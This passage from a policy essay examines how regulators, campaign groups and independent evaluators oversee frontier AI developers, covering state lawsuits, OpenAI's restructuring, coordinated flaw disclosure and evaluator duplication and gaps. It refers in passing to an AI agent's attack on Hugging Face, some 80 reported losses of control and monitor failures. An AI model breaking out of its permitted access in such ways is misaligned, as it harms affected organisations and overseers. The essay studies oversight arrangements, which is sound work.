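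The AI Act avoids much of this by having the Commission supervise general-purpose models directly. Something like a lead authority would be more useful among the American states. They already had a rough model in June 2026, when 42 attorneys general sent OpenAI a single subpoena through New York's office (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*). The subpoena covered consumer matters such as advertising, health data and the treatment of minors. OpenAI had to answer only one request, which could inform all 42 offices. After the Hugging Face attack, though, several states acted separately.

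California would be the obvious lead regulator for OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, but it could face the same suspicion as Ireland. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. That money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta's lawsuit suggests the state is willing to confront the company anyway, but a future attorney general might be more cautious.

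The European procedure works because all the authorities apply the same law and the Board can overrule the lead authority. US states have neither a common AI law nor such a board. They would have to agree on both, with deadlines and shared costs so that one office could not stall a case. They would also face opposition from Washington, where President Trump signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety. A lead regulator with binding powers is even less realistic across national borders, since few governments would let a foreign regulator decide what had happened on their own servers.

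### Why lawyers may advise silence

Legal action can make a developer less open with everyone else. OpenAI told an investigator about more than 80 losses of control. When Bonta announced his lawsuit, he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", as quoted in AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* pointed out that OpenAI had reported these cases itself and that they were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Other developers' lawyers will have noticed how quickly the disclosure was used against the company.

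An outside evaluator adds to the risk because it holds a second set of evidence. The FTC also plans to send demands to third-party organisations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The organisations have not been named, but evaluators with notes from inside the companies would be obvious candidates. California could also seek evaluators' files in its lawsuit. A confidentiality agreement generally can't block a valid subpoena, though a judge can limit who sees the material.

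During an embedded assessment, a safety researcher might want to show Apollo a rough analysis of why a monitor failed, but a lawyer will worry that the analysis speculates about fault and that sharing it with an outsider could end the protection for confidential legal advice. The safest course for the company is to have its lawyers run sensitive investigations and keep the results from evaluators.

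Litigation could also make it harder for Apollo to get the attestations it needs to publish some of what employees tell it. An attestation is a written admission by the company, which an opposing lawyer would want. With California's case pending, OpenAI has a new reason to decline to give one, even when the employee was right.

Developers can use the same legal tools against outsiders. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands* that in 2025, as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. OpenAI asked one of them, The Midas Project, about its contacts with former employees, congressional offices and investors. OpenAI said it was looking for conflicts of interest and links to competitors. The group's founder later said that insurance brokers had refused to cover it after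 the publicity. A small evaluator seeing this might decide to keep fewer notes, which would make its findings harder to check.

### Would developers open up without the threat?

The opposing argument is that companies cooperate voluntarily because they fear the consequences of refusing. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported at the end of July that both companies had briefed the European Commission about their incidents before making them public. The Commission's new powers were about to take effect. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the Commission still considered the voluntary accounts insufficient and followed up with formal requests.

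There is similar evidence from Australia. OpenAI did not disclose the Medicare breach for about a month after documenting it, when no one outside the company was asking. By the time Kwon appeared before the committee, the company had apologised, promised to notify affected parties immediately and offered to support mandatory reporting. Bad publicity may explain this change as well as the inquiry does, since both came at the same time.

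In one good counterexample, OpenAI let METR and Redwood investigate the Hugging Face attack in late July, before the Commission had enforcement powers and before Congress or California had made any known formal demand about it. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement, so OpenAI could expect official questions. Still, it gave both groups access to its transcripts weeks before most regulators had drafted their requests, including material that House members were still waiting for.

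Legal pressure is probably better than voluntary access for obtaining basic facts, but worse for getting them explained. Legislators could require developers to preserve the logs and report a short list of facts after any loss of control, including the date, the systems entered and the organisations affected. Lawyers would then have little reason to advise silence about those facts. Courts or legislatures could also limit the use of evaluators' interview notes in lawsuits. That protection should not cover the developer's original records, because a company could then shield damaging evidence by showing it to an evaluator first.

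## How campaign groups and independent researchers take part

Campaign groups and independent researchers can publish evidence about a developer, persuade officials to use their legal powers, or report flaws they find in its products. Campaign groups can't subpoena the company or place staff in its offices, and most independent researchers can test only what customers can use.

Much useful evidence is already public or available on request. Fortune (2026) reported in July that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had answered a public records request by confirming an ongoing investigation into OpenAI. Corporate filings and a company's past promises can be just as revealing. Campaigners used both in 2025, when OpenAI was trying to change who controlled it.

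### Two campaigns over one restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2019 it created a for-profit company to raise money from investors, capped their profits and put the nonprofit's board in control. In December 2024 it proposed handing the business to a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance a public purpose against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would get shares and run charitable projects in areas such as health care, but would lose control of the business.

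Campaigners took their case to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could go to court to stop the change. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, where the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI has its headquarters in California, where the attorney general supervises charitable assets.

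EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 unions, foundations and civic groups, approached only Bonta. It made its first formal request on 29 January 2025 and filed a petition on 9 April, which would oblige him to respond, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025). In the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the coalition cited the 1990s, when California regulators made nonprofit health providers that became for-profit companies fund independent foundations with the full value of their charitable assets. The coalition wanted Bonta to halt the restructuring, value OpenAI's charitable assets and have them transferred to independent nonprofits. It didn't trust OpenAI's board to protect the assets, because the board had fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and then been forced to take him back.

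Not For Private Gain (2025) wrote to both attorneys general in April. More than 30 people signed the letter, including Nobel laureates, legal scholars and former OpenAI employees, Semafor reported. They argued that the nonprofit should keep control because no amount of money would serve its mission better than control of a leading AI company. They quoted Altman, who had told Congress in 2023 that OpenAI's unusual structure kept it focused on its mission.

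Both campaigns opposed the December plan, but EyesOnOpenAI wanted the charitable assets taken away from OpenAI's nonprofit, while Not For Private Gain wanted that nonprofit to stay in charge. OpenAI could therefore satisfy one group without satisfying the other, and to some extent it did.

### What the attorneys general obtained

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The PBC would still replace the existing for-profit company, and investors' profits would no longer be capped.

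In a second letter to the attorneys general, Not For Private Gain (2025) warned that this kind of control might mean little. A controlling shareholder can elect a company's directors, but those directors would still have to balance the mission against profit. The attorneys general had authority over the nonprofit, so any power it lost over the business would weaken their oversight too. The group asked for the PBC's certificate of incorporation to include a duty to put the mission first. It also wanted the nonprofit to have enough power to enforce that duty, or some equally strong alternative.

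EyesOnOpenAI was less encouraged. Fred Blackwell, chief executive of the San Francisco Foundation, responded that OpenAI should transfer its charitable assets to an independent public trust, according to the foundation's *News Round-Up*.

In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its unusual structure, and that the investments it did secure were conditional on changing that structure soon. It argued that if it couldn't compete, companies with no charitable mission might end up with AGI. This is a serious argument, since a nonprofit in full control of a failing company can't protect much. But it explains why OpenAI needed simpler shares better than it explains why the nonprofit should give up control.

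In late October both attorneys general agreed not to oppose a revised deal. The table compares the terms with the campaigners' main demands. Under its "stop-and-assist" promise, OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first, and would help it instead.

| Demand | Campaign | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit keeps control | Not For Private Gain | Partly: it appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them, but no longer manages the business |
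| Mission comes before profit | Not For Private Gain | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Majority of independent directors | Not For Private Gain | Yes, but the PBC's board decides who is independent |
| Keep the stop-and-assist promise | Not For Private Gain | Yes, but not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Not For Private Gain | No |
| Keep the profit caps | Not For Private Gain | No |
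| Transfer assets to independent nonprofits | EyesOnOpenAI | No: OpenAI's own nonprofit got a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion |
| Full accounting of the charitable assets | EyesOnOpenAI | No valuation in the published terms |

The most important gain concerns the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive Transluce's unredacted report. The committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may not sit on the PBC's board but can attend all board meetings and gets the same information as the directors.

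The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also gives Bonta's office regular access to the company. Senior PBC staff must be available to meet with the office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's strategy committee twice a year. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a sale of control or a change of mission, and Bonta can hire experts to review such deals at the nonprofit's expense. A San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

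Still, the nonprofit's control has weak points. It lasts only while the nonprofit holds a special class of shares, which its board is free to give up. When the deal closed, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the PBC's board. Not For Private Gain found that the PBC's certificate of incorporation also lets other shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any year. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did try to in 2023, when it fired Altman, but it failed, so his point largely stands.

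Outsiders also cannot easily judge whether the nonprofit got a fair price. Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis as an independent financial adviser, but its announcement does not include a valuation. California relied on OpenAI's representation that the deal was financially fair when it agreed not to object.

In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain judged the result contrary to OpenAI's mission but substantially better than the December plan.

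### What the campaigns caused

The campaigns can't claim much credit for starting the investigations. Delaware opened its review on 9 October 2024, almost four months before EyesOnOpenAI's first formal request. California had asked OpenAI for answers by 8 January 2025, according to The Markup (2025). In a press release, the coalition called itself one of the driving forces behind California's investigation (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). Its members may have pressed Bonta informally before January, but its formal requests came too late to support that claim.

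There is better evidence that they influenced the May reversal, which came 26 days after the petition. OpenAI (2025) attributed the decision to "hearing from civic leaders" and to discussions with both attorneys general. A company has reason to present a forced retreat as listening to the community, but OpenAI could have credited the attorneys general alone. Delaware credited prompting by its own attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and by Bonta.

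OpenAI also had its own reason to keep the nonprofit in control. In February 2025 a consortium led by Elon Musk's company xAI made a formal takeover offer, as OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, later testified in court (DW covered the trial). That month, before either campaign had published its April demands, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights to fend off such a bid.

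The best evidence that campaigners influenced the October terms is how closely some of them match what Not For Private Gain requested. It asked for a mission-first duty in the certificate of incorporation, and the attorneys general obtained one for safety decisions. But OpenAI's previous for-profit company had a similar rule in its operating agreement, so government lawyers could easily have thought of it themselves. Neither the Delaware announcement nor the California memorandum credits campaigners with any of the terms.

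The campaigns probably helped cause the reversal and may have sharpened the final terms. They depended on two officials who could sue OpenAI. Without that threat, OpenAI could have ignored the letters much more easily.

Since then, EyesOnOpenAI has been less successful at getting Bonta to reopen the deal. In May 2026 it asked him to revisit the agreement, citing evidence from the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, including Altman's text messages with Microsoft executives. It later asked him to investigate OpenAI's contract with the chip company Cerebras for self-dealing, as Russell reported in The Sacramento Bee. Bonta's November lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack doesn't meet either request.

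### Subpoenas and grants

OpenAI also put pressure on its critics. In its May 2025 letter to Bonta, it accused its "most powerful detractors", including Musk, of sponsoring a false narrative for commercial gain. Its subpoenas to nonprofit critics that year reflected the same suspicion. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode received two in early August, one for the group and one for himself.

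Several of the recipients had been trying to influence the attorneys general. The San Francisco Foundation had helped lead the petition. Calvin had signed Not For Private Gain's May letter, as had Tyler Whitmer of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which also received a subpoena.

Besides looking for conflicts of interest, OpenAI used the subpoenas to preserve evidence for the case against Musk, according to Jason Kwon, who said Encode had sided with Musk early on. He added that OpenAI wasn't suing Encode or Calvin and that having a sheriff deliver subpoenas is standard procedure, The Decoder reported. The nonprofits thought the demands were much too broad and looked like intimidation, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

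OpenAI was entitled to ask whether Musk was secretly paying groups that supported his case. But it also demanded all of The Midas Project's communications with journalists, far more than it needed to find out who funds the group. Such a demand could expose employees who had spoken to campaigners in confidence, and a small nonprofit has to spend time and pay legal fees to respond even if it has nothing to hide.

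The best-known recipients kept speaking out after the subpoenas. Calvin and Whitmer both signed Not For Private Gain's assessment of the deal in November 2025, and EyesOnOpenAI was still pressing Bonta the following year. It is harder to know how many smaller groups decided to stay out of the dispute.

Money can also discourage criticism, and more quietly. In December 2025 OpenAI's foundation announced grants of $40.5 million to 208 nonprofits, about $195,000 each on average, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). The grants were for work such as mental health support for veterans, and the foundation may have had no other motive. But a community group that hopes for another grant has a reason not to sign a petition against OpenAI. The researchers' open letter on commercial ties raised a similar concern about evaluators.

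### Reporting a flaw to every developer it affects

Independent researchers who find a flaw in a model may have no safe place to report it. The developer's terms of use may forbid the tests that revealed the flaw, so the researchers risk losing their accounts or being sued. The same flaw may also affect competing models, and if only one company fixes it, the other companies' customers remain unprotected.

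Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposed adapting a practice from computer security called coordinated disclosure. Researchers report a flaw privately and give those responsible time to fix it before they publish. The proposal has three parts:

- **A standard report.** Researchers would record the system and version, when they saw the flaw, how to reproduce it, and which of the developer's policies it violates. They would also follow agreed rules on how to test responsibly.
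- **Legal protection.** Developers would run disclosure programmes covering a broad range of flaws and promise not to punish researchers who test in good faith. Such a promise is known as a safe harbour.
- **Shared routing.** A coordinating body would pass each report to every developer that might be affected, and to others who need to act, such as companies that build products on the model.

Suppose 20 researchers each find a different flaw that affects five developers. Working alone, they would have to send 100 reports under five sets of rules. With a coordinating body, they would send 20, and the body might also alert a small developer that no researcher had thought to contact.

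The coordinating body would hold reports of dangerous, unfixed flaws, which would attract attackers. It would also need enough staff to weed out weak or duplicate reports. A safe harbour has limits too, because a developer can promise not to sue a researcher but can't make that promise for a customer whose data the researcher exposed. These problems don't make the idea unworkable, since computer security has faced similar ones for decades. But a developer can dismiss a model's flaw as a fluke more easily than a software bug, because the model may misbehave once in a thousand attempts, while a bug usually either exists or doesn't.

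Developers have adopted parts of the proposal, some before the paper appeared. OpenAI has paid for reports of security bugs since 2023, though its original programme excluded jailbreaks. Anthropic began inviting researchers to look for ways around its safeguards in 2024. In 2025 OpenAI offered a reward for defeating its protections against biological misuse, but it made participants sign a nondisclosure agreement, so they couldn't warn another developer themselves. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities with one another. A report to one member could therefore reach several large developers, but only if the first one passes it on. None of these arrangements lets an outsider send one report to everyone affected.

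### Private negotiation and public criticism

Coordinated disclosure combines private cooperation with the threat of publicity, because the developer knows that the researcher will eventually publish. Campaigners and negotiators can produce a similar effect when they work separately. During OpenAI's restructuring, the attorneys general negotiated with the company in private while campaigners criticised the plan in public. The campaigners' open letters gave the officials arguments to use and showed them that a weak deal would be unpopular. The officials could obtain promises that a court can enforce, which campaigners could not get through open letters alone.

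Each can also hinder the other. The company can cite a negotiated deal when answering its critics. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that the OpenAI Foundation operated under the oversight of "not 1 but 2 state attorneys general", according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The jury sided with OpenAI, though possibly for other reasons. Critics who think a deal's terms are weak must therefore argue against the officials who signed it as well as the company. Some did so immediately, as in San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*.

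Public criticism can make private work harder. A company that feels under attack may become suspicious of employees who talk to outsiders, and evaluators depend on those employees. Mikita Balesni's account of his dismissal, which OpenAI disputes, fits this pattern. But METR kept its access after publicly criticizing Anthropic's February risk report. Specific criticism of a document may be easier for a company to accept than a campaign against its whole structure.

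These are individual cases, and no one can know what the attorneys general would have obtained without the campaigns. But Not For Private Gain's conduct after the deal is a good model for combining the two approaches. It praised the improvements and thanked both officials, then published five signs to watch for over the next year, including a nonprofit chief executive who is independent of the PBC and full-time staff for the Safety and Security Committee. Campaigners could draw up this list because California had published its memorandum, though they couldn't fully assess the committee's powers because a September 2024 document defining them is not public.

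Evaluators can give campaigners similar material without joining a campaign. Transluce, for example, needs to maintain a working relationship with OpenAI, but a campaign group can read Transluce's published list of requests that OpenAI refused and ask an attorney general to find out why.

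## Duplicated work, conflicting demands and gaps

A developer that deals with more outside parties isn't necessarily better examined. The parties may repeat one another's work, make conflicting demands, or leave a question unexamined because each thinks another has covered it. Developers began embedding evaluators only in the autumn of 2026, so there is little evidence about these failures, and much of the concern about them rests on argument or on experience in other industries.

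### When a second check is worth having

In a hypothetical example, two evaluators look for the same fault in a model, and each has a 60% chance of catching it. The second evaluator adds less if it tends to miss the fault when the first does. The correlation between their misses, ρ, is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if each evaluator misses the fault whenever the other does.

Call each evaluator's chance of catching the fault p, so that each misses it with probability 1 − p. If the misses are independent, both evaluators miss the fault with probability (1 − p)². If they tend to miss it together, that probability rises by the covariance, which equals the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. For a yes-or-no event such as a miss, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Both evaluators have the same one, so multiplying the two gives p(1 − p), and:

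P(both miss) = (1 − p)² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.6, this comes to 0.16 + 0.24ρ.

| Correlation of misses | Both miss | At least one catches the fault | Gain from the second evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 84% | 24 points |
| 0.5 | 28% | 72% | 12 points |
| 1 | 40% | 60% | None |

Hiring a second evaluator is wasteful duplication when its misses have a correlation of 1 with the first's, and becomes more useful as the correlation falls to 0. A weaker evaluator can be the better choice if it uses a different method. Suppose the first evaluator has a 60% chance of catching a fault and the second has only a 40% chance. If their misses are independent, the pair catches the fault 76% of the time (1 − 0.4 × 0.6), which is more often than two 60% evaluators whose misses have a correlation of 0.5. The Frontier Model Forum similarly concludes that confidence in a model's safety grows when independent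 parties agree after using different methods.

Evaluators can miss the same faults when they share a checkpoint, records or tools. If a developer gives them all the same checkpoint, none will see a fault that appears only in another checkpoint. Shared records have the same effect, as in the two reports on the Hugging Face attack. If every team has the same AI model read its transcripts, they will all miss what that model misses.

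Limits on access can also cause assessors to duplicate each other's work. If OpenAI authorised the same few employees to speak to all its assessors, every assessor would hear the same account.

The evaluators may also think alike. Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) observed in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* that most of the established evaluators had strong ties to the developers, though they conceded that this is partly unavoidable because people with the necessary skills often know each other. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts diversity among the main strengths of outside evaluation, along with independence and the number of people willing to help. A developer gets little of that diversity if it keeps inviting the same few organisations. METR has received access from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, so a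 weakness in its methods could go unnoticed at all three.

Nobody appears to have measured how correlated real evaluators' errors are. A developer could estimate this by planting known faults in a test model and recording which ones each evaluator missed.

### What each extra party costs

Every evaluator needs help from the developer's staff. METR received answers to more than two dozen questions for its review of a single section of Anthropic's February risk report. Suppose that five evaluators each ask 25 questions, and that 15 of these are the same for everyone. The staff write 125 answers when 65 would have been enough (15 shared answers and 10 particular ones for each evaluator). The 60 repeated answers add no new information, so this duplication is wasteful even if the evaluators then use very different methods.

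The burden falls on the few employees who understand a given training run or safeguard. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a common standard would at least save time negotiating terms. But they give no figures for the staff hours evaluators take up, and a developer that finds evaluators inconvenient has a reason to exaggerate the hours.

Additional evaluators also compete for time before a release. If a developer sets aside 20 business days and admits four evaluators one after another, each gets five days. If it admits them all at once, each gets 20, but the same employees have to support four teams simultaneously. A longer testing period can delay the release.

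There is better evidence that short testing windows do harm, since SecureBio had to scale back its plans for testing Astra. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, so they rely on public benchmarks and shared advice on prompting. Short windows may therefore lead each evaluator to catch less and make evaluators more likely to miss the same things, because they are using the same tests.

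Secrets could also leak from each new party. If six parties each had an independent 1% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one such leak would be 5.9% (1 − 0.99⁶). The 1% is invented, and no one has published a real rate for evaluators.

Outside testing has caused accidents. In August 2026 OpenAI described incidents that had occurred during outside cyber evaluations of its models and announced a review of how it handles all outside testing, including how it agrees on scope and when it lets testers connect a model to the internet or lower its safeguards. OpenAI said it wanted independent testing to continue, but an accident at one evaluator can lead to stricter terms for evaluators that did nothing wrong.

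### Incompatible requests and contradictory findings

Outsiders' demands on a developer sometimes conflict. One may want a flaw fixed immediately, while another needs the model to stay the same until its tests are finished. If the developer releases a new version halfway through, the two evaluators will be testing different models. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change significantly over 20 business days, and that repeating a test requires lasting access to the same version. The developer can satisfy both evaluators by fixing the flaw in a new version and keeping the old one available, though this takes more computing power and adds some security risk.

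Documents under review also change. METR reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February report, then published an updated review covering changes Anthropic was expected to make. It promised another update if anything in the final text materially affected its opinions. Readers could therefore tell which version METR had assessed.

Other conflicts are harder to resolve. Locking away the main model after the Hugging Face attack was sensible containment, but it kept the investigators from questioning the model. A security reviewer will generally want as few people as possible to handle a version without safeguards, while an evaluator of dangerous capabilities needs access to one. At present, the developer usually decides which risk is greater.

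Evaluators can also reach different conclusions about the same model. The British and American institutes, for example, used different tests and formed different impressions of Claude's cyber abilities. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) attributes disagreements between evaluators to differences in their risk categories, their benchmarks and the tasks they set when attacking a model. It warns that results are hard to use for improving a product, regulating it or informing other countries unless the test conditions can be compared.

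Two evaluators who disagree should first compare their set-ups. The Frontier Model Forum reports that rerunning a test often uncovers errors in the original or shows that small changes in a prompt affect the result. If the set-ups match and the evaluators still disagree about how serious the risk is, publishing both opinions is better than forcing a compromise. Officials can then see that the evidence is weak, which a joint statement might hide. The disagreement does more harm if only one opinion is published, because the developer will be tempted to make sure it is the reassuring one.

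Evaluators also worry that others could lose access if one of them publishes something harsh. METR and Redwood admitted that a similar worry had influenced their Hugging Face report. But there is no well-documented case of a developer ending one evaluator's access because of what another published, and METR's access at Anthropic grew after it criticised the company. The closest evidence is OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. Evaluators lost contacts inside the company as a result, but OpenAI still signed an agreement with METR the following month.

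### Choosing the most lenient evaluator

Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that, without coordination, companies may shop around for the evaluator with the lowest standards. They imagine a law that requires an accredited organisation to evaluate each model before release. Any accredited evaluator could then give a developer the approval it needs, so the least demanding ones would attract the most customers.

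The paper predicts that the problem will get worse over time. An evaluator that loses business whenever it finds a serious risk will tend to read ambiguous evidence favourably, and may report minor problems to look diligent. As it finds fewer serious risks, spending on better methods seems less necessary, so it becomes even less likely to find such risks.

Adding evaluators makes a dangerous fault more likely to come to light if they all publish, but easier to hide if the developer chooses which reports to release. With the invented numbers used earlier, two independent evaluators who both publish will reveal the fault 84% of the time. If the developer can choose which report to release, it needs only one evaluator to miss the fault. The chance of that is 64% (1 − 0.6²) with two evaluators, compared with 40% with one and 92% with five.

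The evidence for this comes mainly from outside AI. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and overlooked signs of fraud before Enron collapsed. They also cite research which found that such incentives systematically bias financial auditors towards management. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention press reports that Facebook and Google suppressed unwelcome research. Those cases concern the companies' own staff, so they are weaker evidence about outside evaluators.

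Neither paper documents a frontier developer dropping a strict evaluator for a lenient one. Even OpenAI's critics respected the four organisations it chose in November, which suggests it was not seeking lenient ones. Developers would be more tempted to switch if a law made an evaluator's approval a condition of release, because an honest "no" would then hurt them far more.

### When each party assumes that another has checked

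An outside party may do less if it believes someone else is already examining the developer. An official who knows that METR is working inside OpenAI might not ask for the company's monitoring records. METR, whose scope is narrow, might assume a regulator already has them.

If two evaluators each relax because they rely on the other, this can cancel the benefit of having a second one. Suppose, as an invented example, that one evaluator working alone catches a fault 60% of the time. If two independent evaluators relax and each one's chance falls below about 37%, the pair catches the fault less often than one careful evaluator would (1 − 0.63² is about 60%). It is unclear how much real evaluators relax, if at all.

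Gaps also form because evaluators prefer certain subjects. Gruetzemacher and colleagues warned that effort would be poorly spread if half the evaluators studied deception while nobody studied the concentration of power or planning over long periods. Of the six evaluators they listed in September 2023, three covered some form of deception and none listed concentration of power. They suggest that organisations may choose risks on which they can make quick progress, especially if funders reward it. OpenAI's November assessments left a similar gap around the company's public commitments.

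Outsiders can miss such gaps when a developer gives them a list of respected testers. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked OpenAI which organisations had tested its model and which broad risks each had covered. OpenAI named the American and British institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as "an additional layer of validation for key risks" and referred to its published system cards for some of the findings. A reader can't tell from that answer which risks had two testers and which had none.

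Press coverage can widen the misunderstanding. ITPro introduced the November agreements as giving four organisations access "to ensure its AI models are doing as they should". The article later described the narrower scopes, but a reader who stopped at the opening would think the evaluators were checking everything. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs complained in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the things left unreviewed "are never the things a press release mentions". He offered no study to support this, although companies do rarely publicise what they have excluded from review.

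### Maps, shared files and a coordinator

Possible remedies range from a public list to a new international body. The table is a rough judgement of what each could do.

| Remedy | Wasted work | Conflicts | Choice of a lenient evaluator | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published coverage map | Reduces some | Little effect | Makes it easier to notice | Exposes them |
| Shared briefing and evidence store | Reduces much of it | Helps evaluators compare results | Little effect | Little effect |
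| Coordinating evaluator | Reduces much of it | Helps with timing | Little effect | Finds them, but can't compel access |
| International consortium | Reduces much of it | Sets common standards | Assigns the evaluators | Assigns someone to each risk |
| Pooled fund | Reduces some | Little effect | Selects and pays the assessors | Can pay to fill them |

The easiest way to reduce duplicated work and gaps is a coverage map. It would list the questions worth asking about a developer, including those nobody had examined, and record who had examined each of the others, on which version of the model, for how long and with what access. A simple tick beside each question would be misleading, because four days of prompting would look the same as four months inside the company.

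The map should include every evaluation from the day the parties sign the agreement, so that a developer can't quietly abandon one that is going badly, as companies could in METR's four-company pilot. Someone outside the company should also choose the questions, or the developer could leave out the awkward ones. A detailed public map might show attackers which safeguards no one had tested, so officials and evaluators could keep a fuller version confidential. Even a perfect map would only show where the gaps are, and someone would still have to get access and do the missing evaluations.

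A shared briefing would save the most staff time. The developer could explain its systems to all the evaluators at once and put its answers, technical documents and records in a secure store. The Frontier Model Forum recommends telling testers about known vulnerabilities so they don't waste effort rediscovering them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says the field lacks good ways to warn everyone affected by a flaw, and a store could also help with that.

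But evaluators who read the same files will tend to miss the same things. In the invented example, if a shared store raised the correlation between their misses from 0 to 0.5, the pair's chance of catching the fault would fall from 84% to 72%. One break-in to the store could also expose everything in it. Evaluators could keep most of the benefit by sharing only background facts. Each team would still draw its own sample from the original records, interview its own witnesses and withhold its conclusions from the others until it had finished a draft.

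Developers already do much of the coordinating, as OpenAI did for GPT-5. A developer could instead give this job to one of the evaluators, which would keep the timetable, combine overlapping requests and identify questions that nobody was working on. An evaluator would be more likely than the developer to point out a gap that would embarrass the developer.

An organisation that coordinates evaluators' dealings with a developer could become a bottleneck, as the lead authority can in European data protection. It would also be an obvious target for capture, because a developer that kept it happy could influence how all the other organisations were treated. A coordinator that wanted to protect its own access might also discourage another evaluator's difficult request. METR would be a natural choice, but it has few staff to spare and already works inside several companies. Rotating the role would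 help. So would a rule that any evaluator can go directly to the developer and publish without the coordinator's approval, because the coordinator would then have little power over anyone's judgement.

### An international consortium

In 2023, Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed a much more ambitious arrangement, an international consortium of developers and outside evaluators that would set standards, advise regulators and certify evaluators. It would also coordinate the response when a dangerous ability was discovered, for example by helping several developers pause work on models that might share it.

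The process would begin before training:

1. A developer applies to the consortium to train a new system.
2. The consortium decides, mainly from the amount of computing power involved, whether this is a "frontier" system, at the limit of current capabilities, or a less advanced "fringe" one.
3. It assigns parts of the evaluation to certified organisations according to their strengths. For a frontier system, they keep attacking the model throughout training to look for unexpected dangers.
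4. Each evaluator writes a report and recommends approving or rejecting the system.
5. The consortium passes any new danger to other evaluators and developers, and updates its standards.

Having a consortium assign evaluators would address most of these failures. Developers could not shop for a lenient evaluator, because they would no longer choose their own. The consortium could assign an evaluator to every serious risk, and two where an independent check was worthwhile. It would offer a limited number of certificates for each kind of risk, so evaluators would compete on the quality of their methods. The paper also discusses keeping evaluators anonymous to protect them from retaliation, but expresses doubt that this would work in a field where people know one another.

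The limit on certificates has a drawback that the paper underestimates. If only two organisations could examine models for deception, and both had learned from the same people, they would probably tend to miss the same deception. A newcomer with an unusual method might be more useful but unable to get certified.

The consortium would set the prices of evaluations to give evaluators a reason to cover unpopular risks as well as fashionable ones. But competition law generally forbids competitors to fix prices, and the paper acknowledges that American antitrust law applies to nonprofits too. It suggests that regulators or developers could mandate the prices, or that the law could make an exception. A mandate from a regulator would be much safer legally than one from the developers, because the developers would be buying the service together. Agreements among rivals to pause development could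 raise similar legal questions.

The paper lists many ways the consortium could fail. It might turn into a lobby for its members, or set standards that no one enforces. Developers might join only to steer the rules, or to learn from others without contributing. Talented staff might leave for better pay, and governments might use it for political ends, turning it into what the political scientist Julia Gray calls a "zombie", an organisation that still exists but no longer makes progress. It could also add another layer of communication without removing any.

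For these reasons, the small trial the paper suggests, with willing evaluators and one frontier developer, is more realistic than the full plan. Parts of the plan now exist separately. The AI Evaluator Forum has a standard, government institutes compare methods, and California is creating a registry of auditors. None of them can prevent developers from shopping around for evaluators, because they can't assign an evaluator to a developer that doesn't want it.

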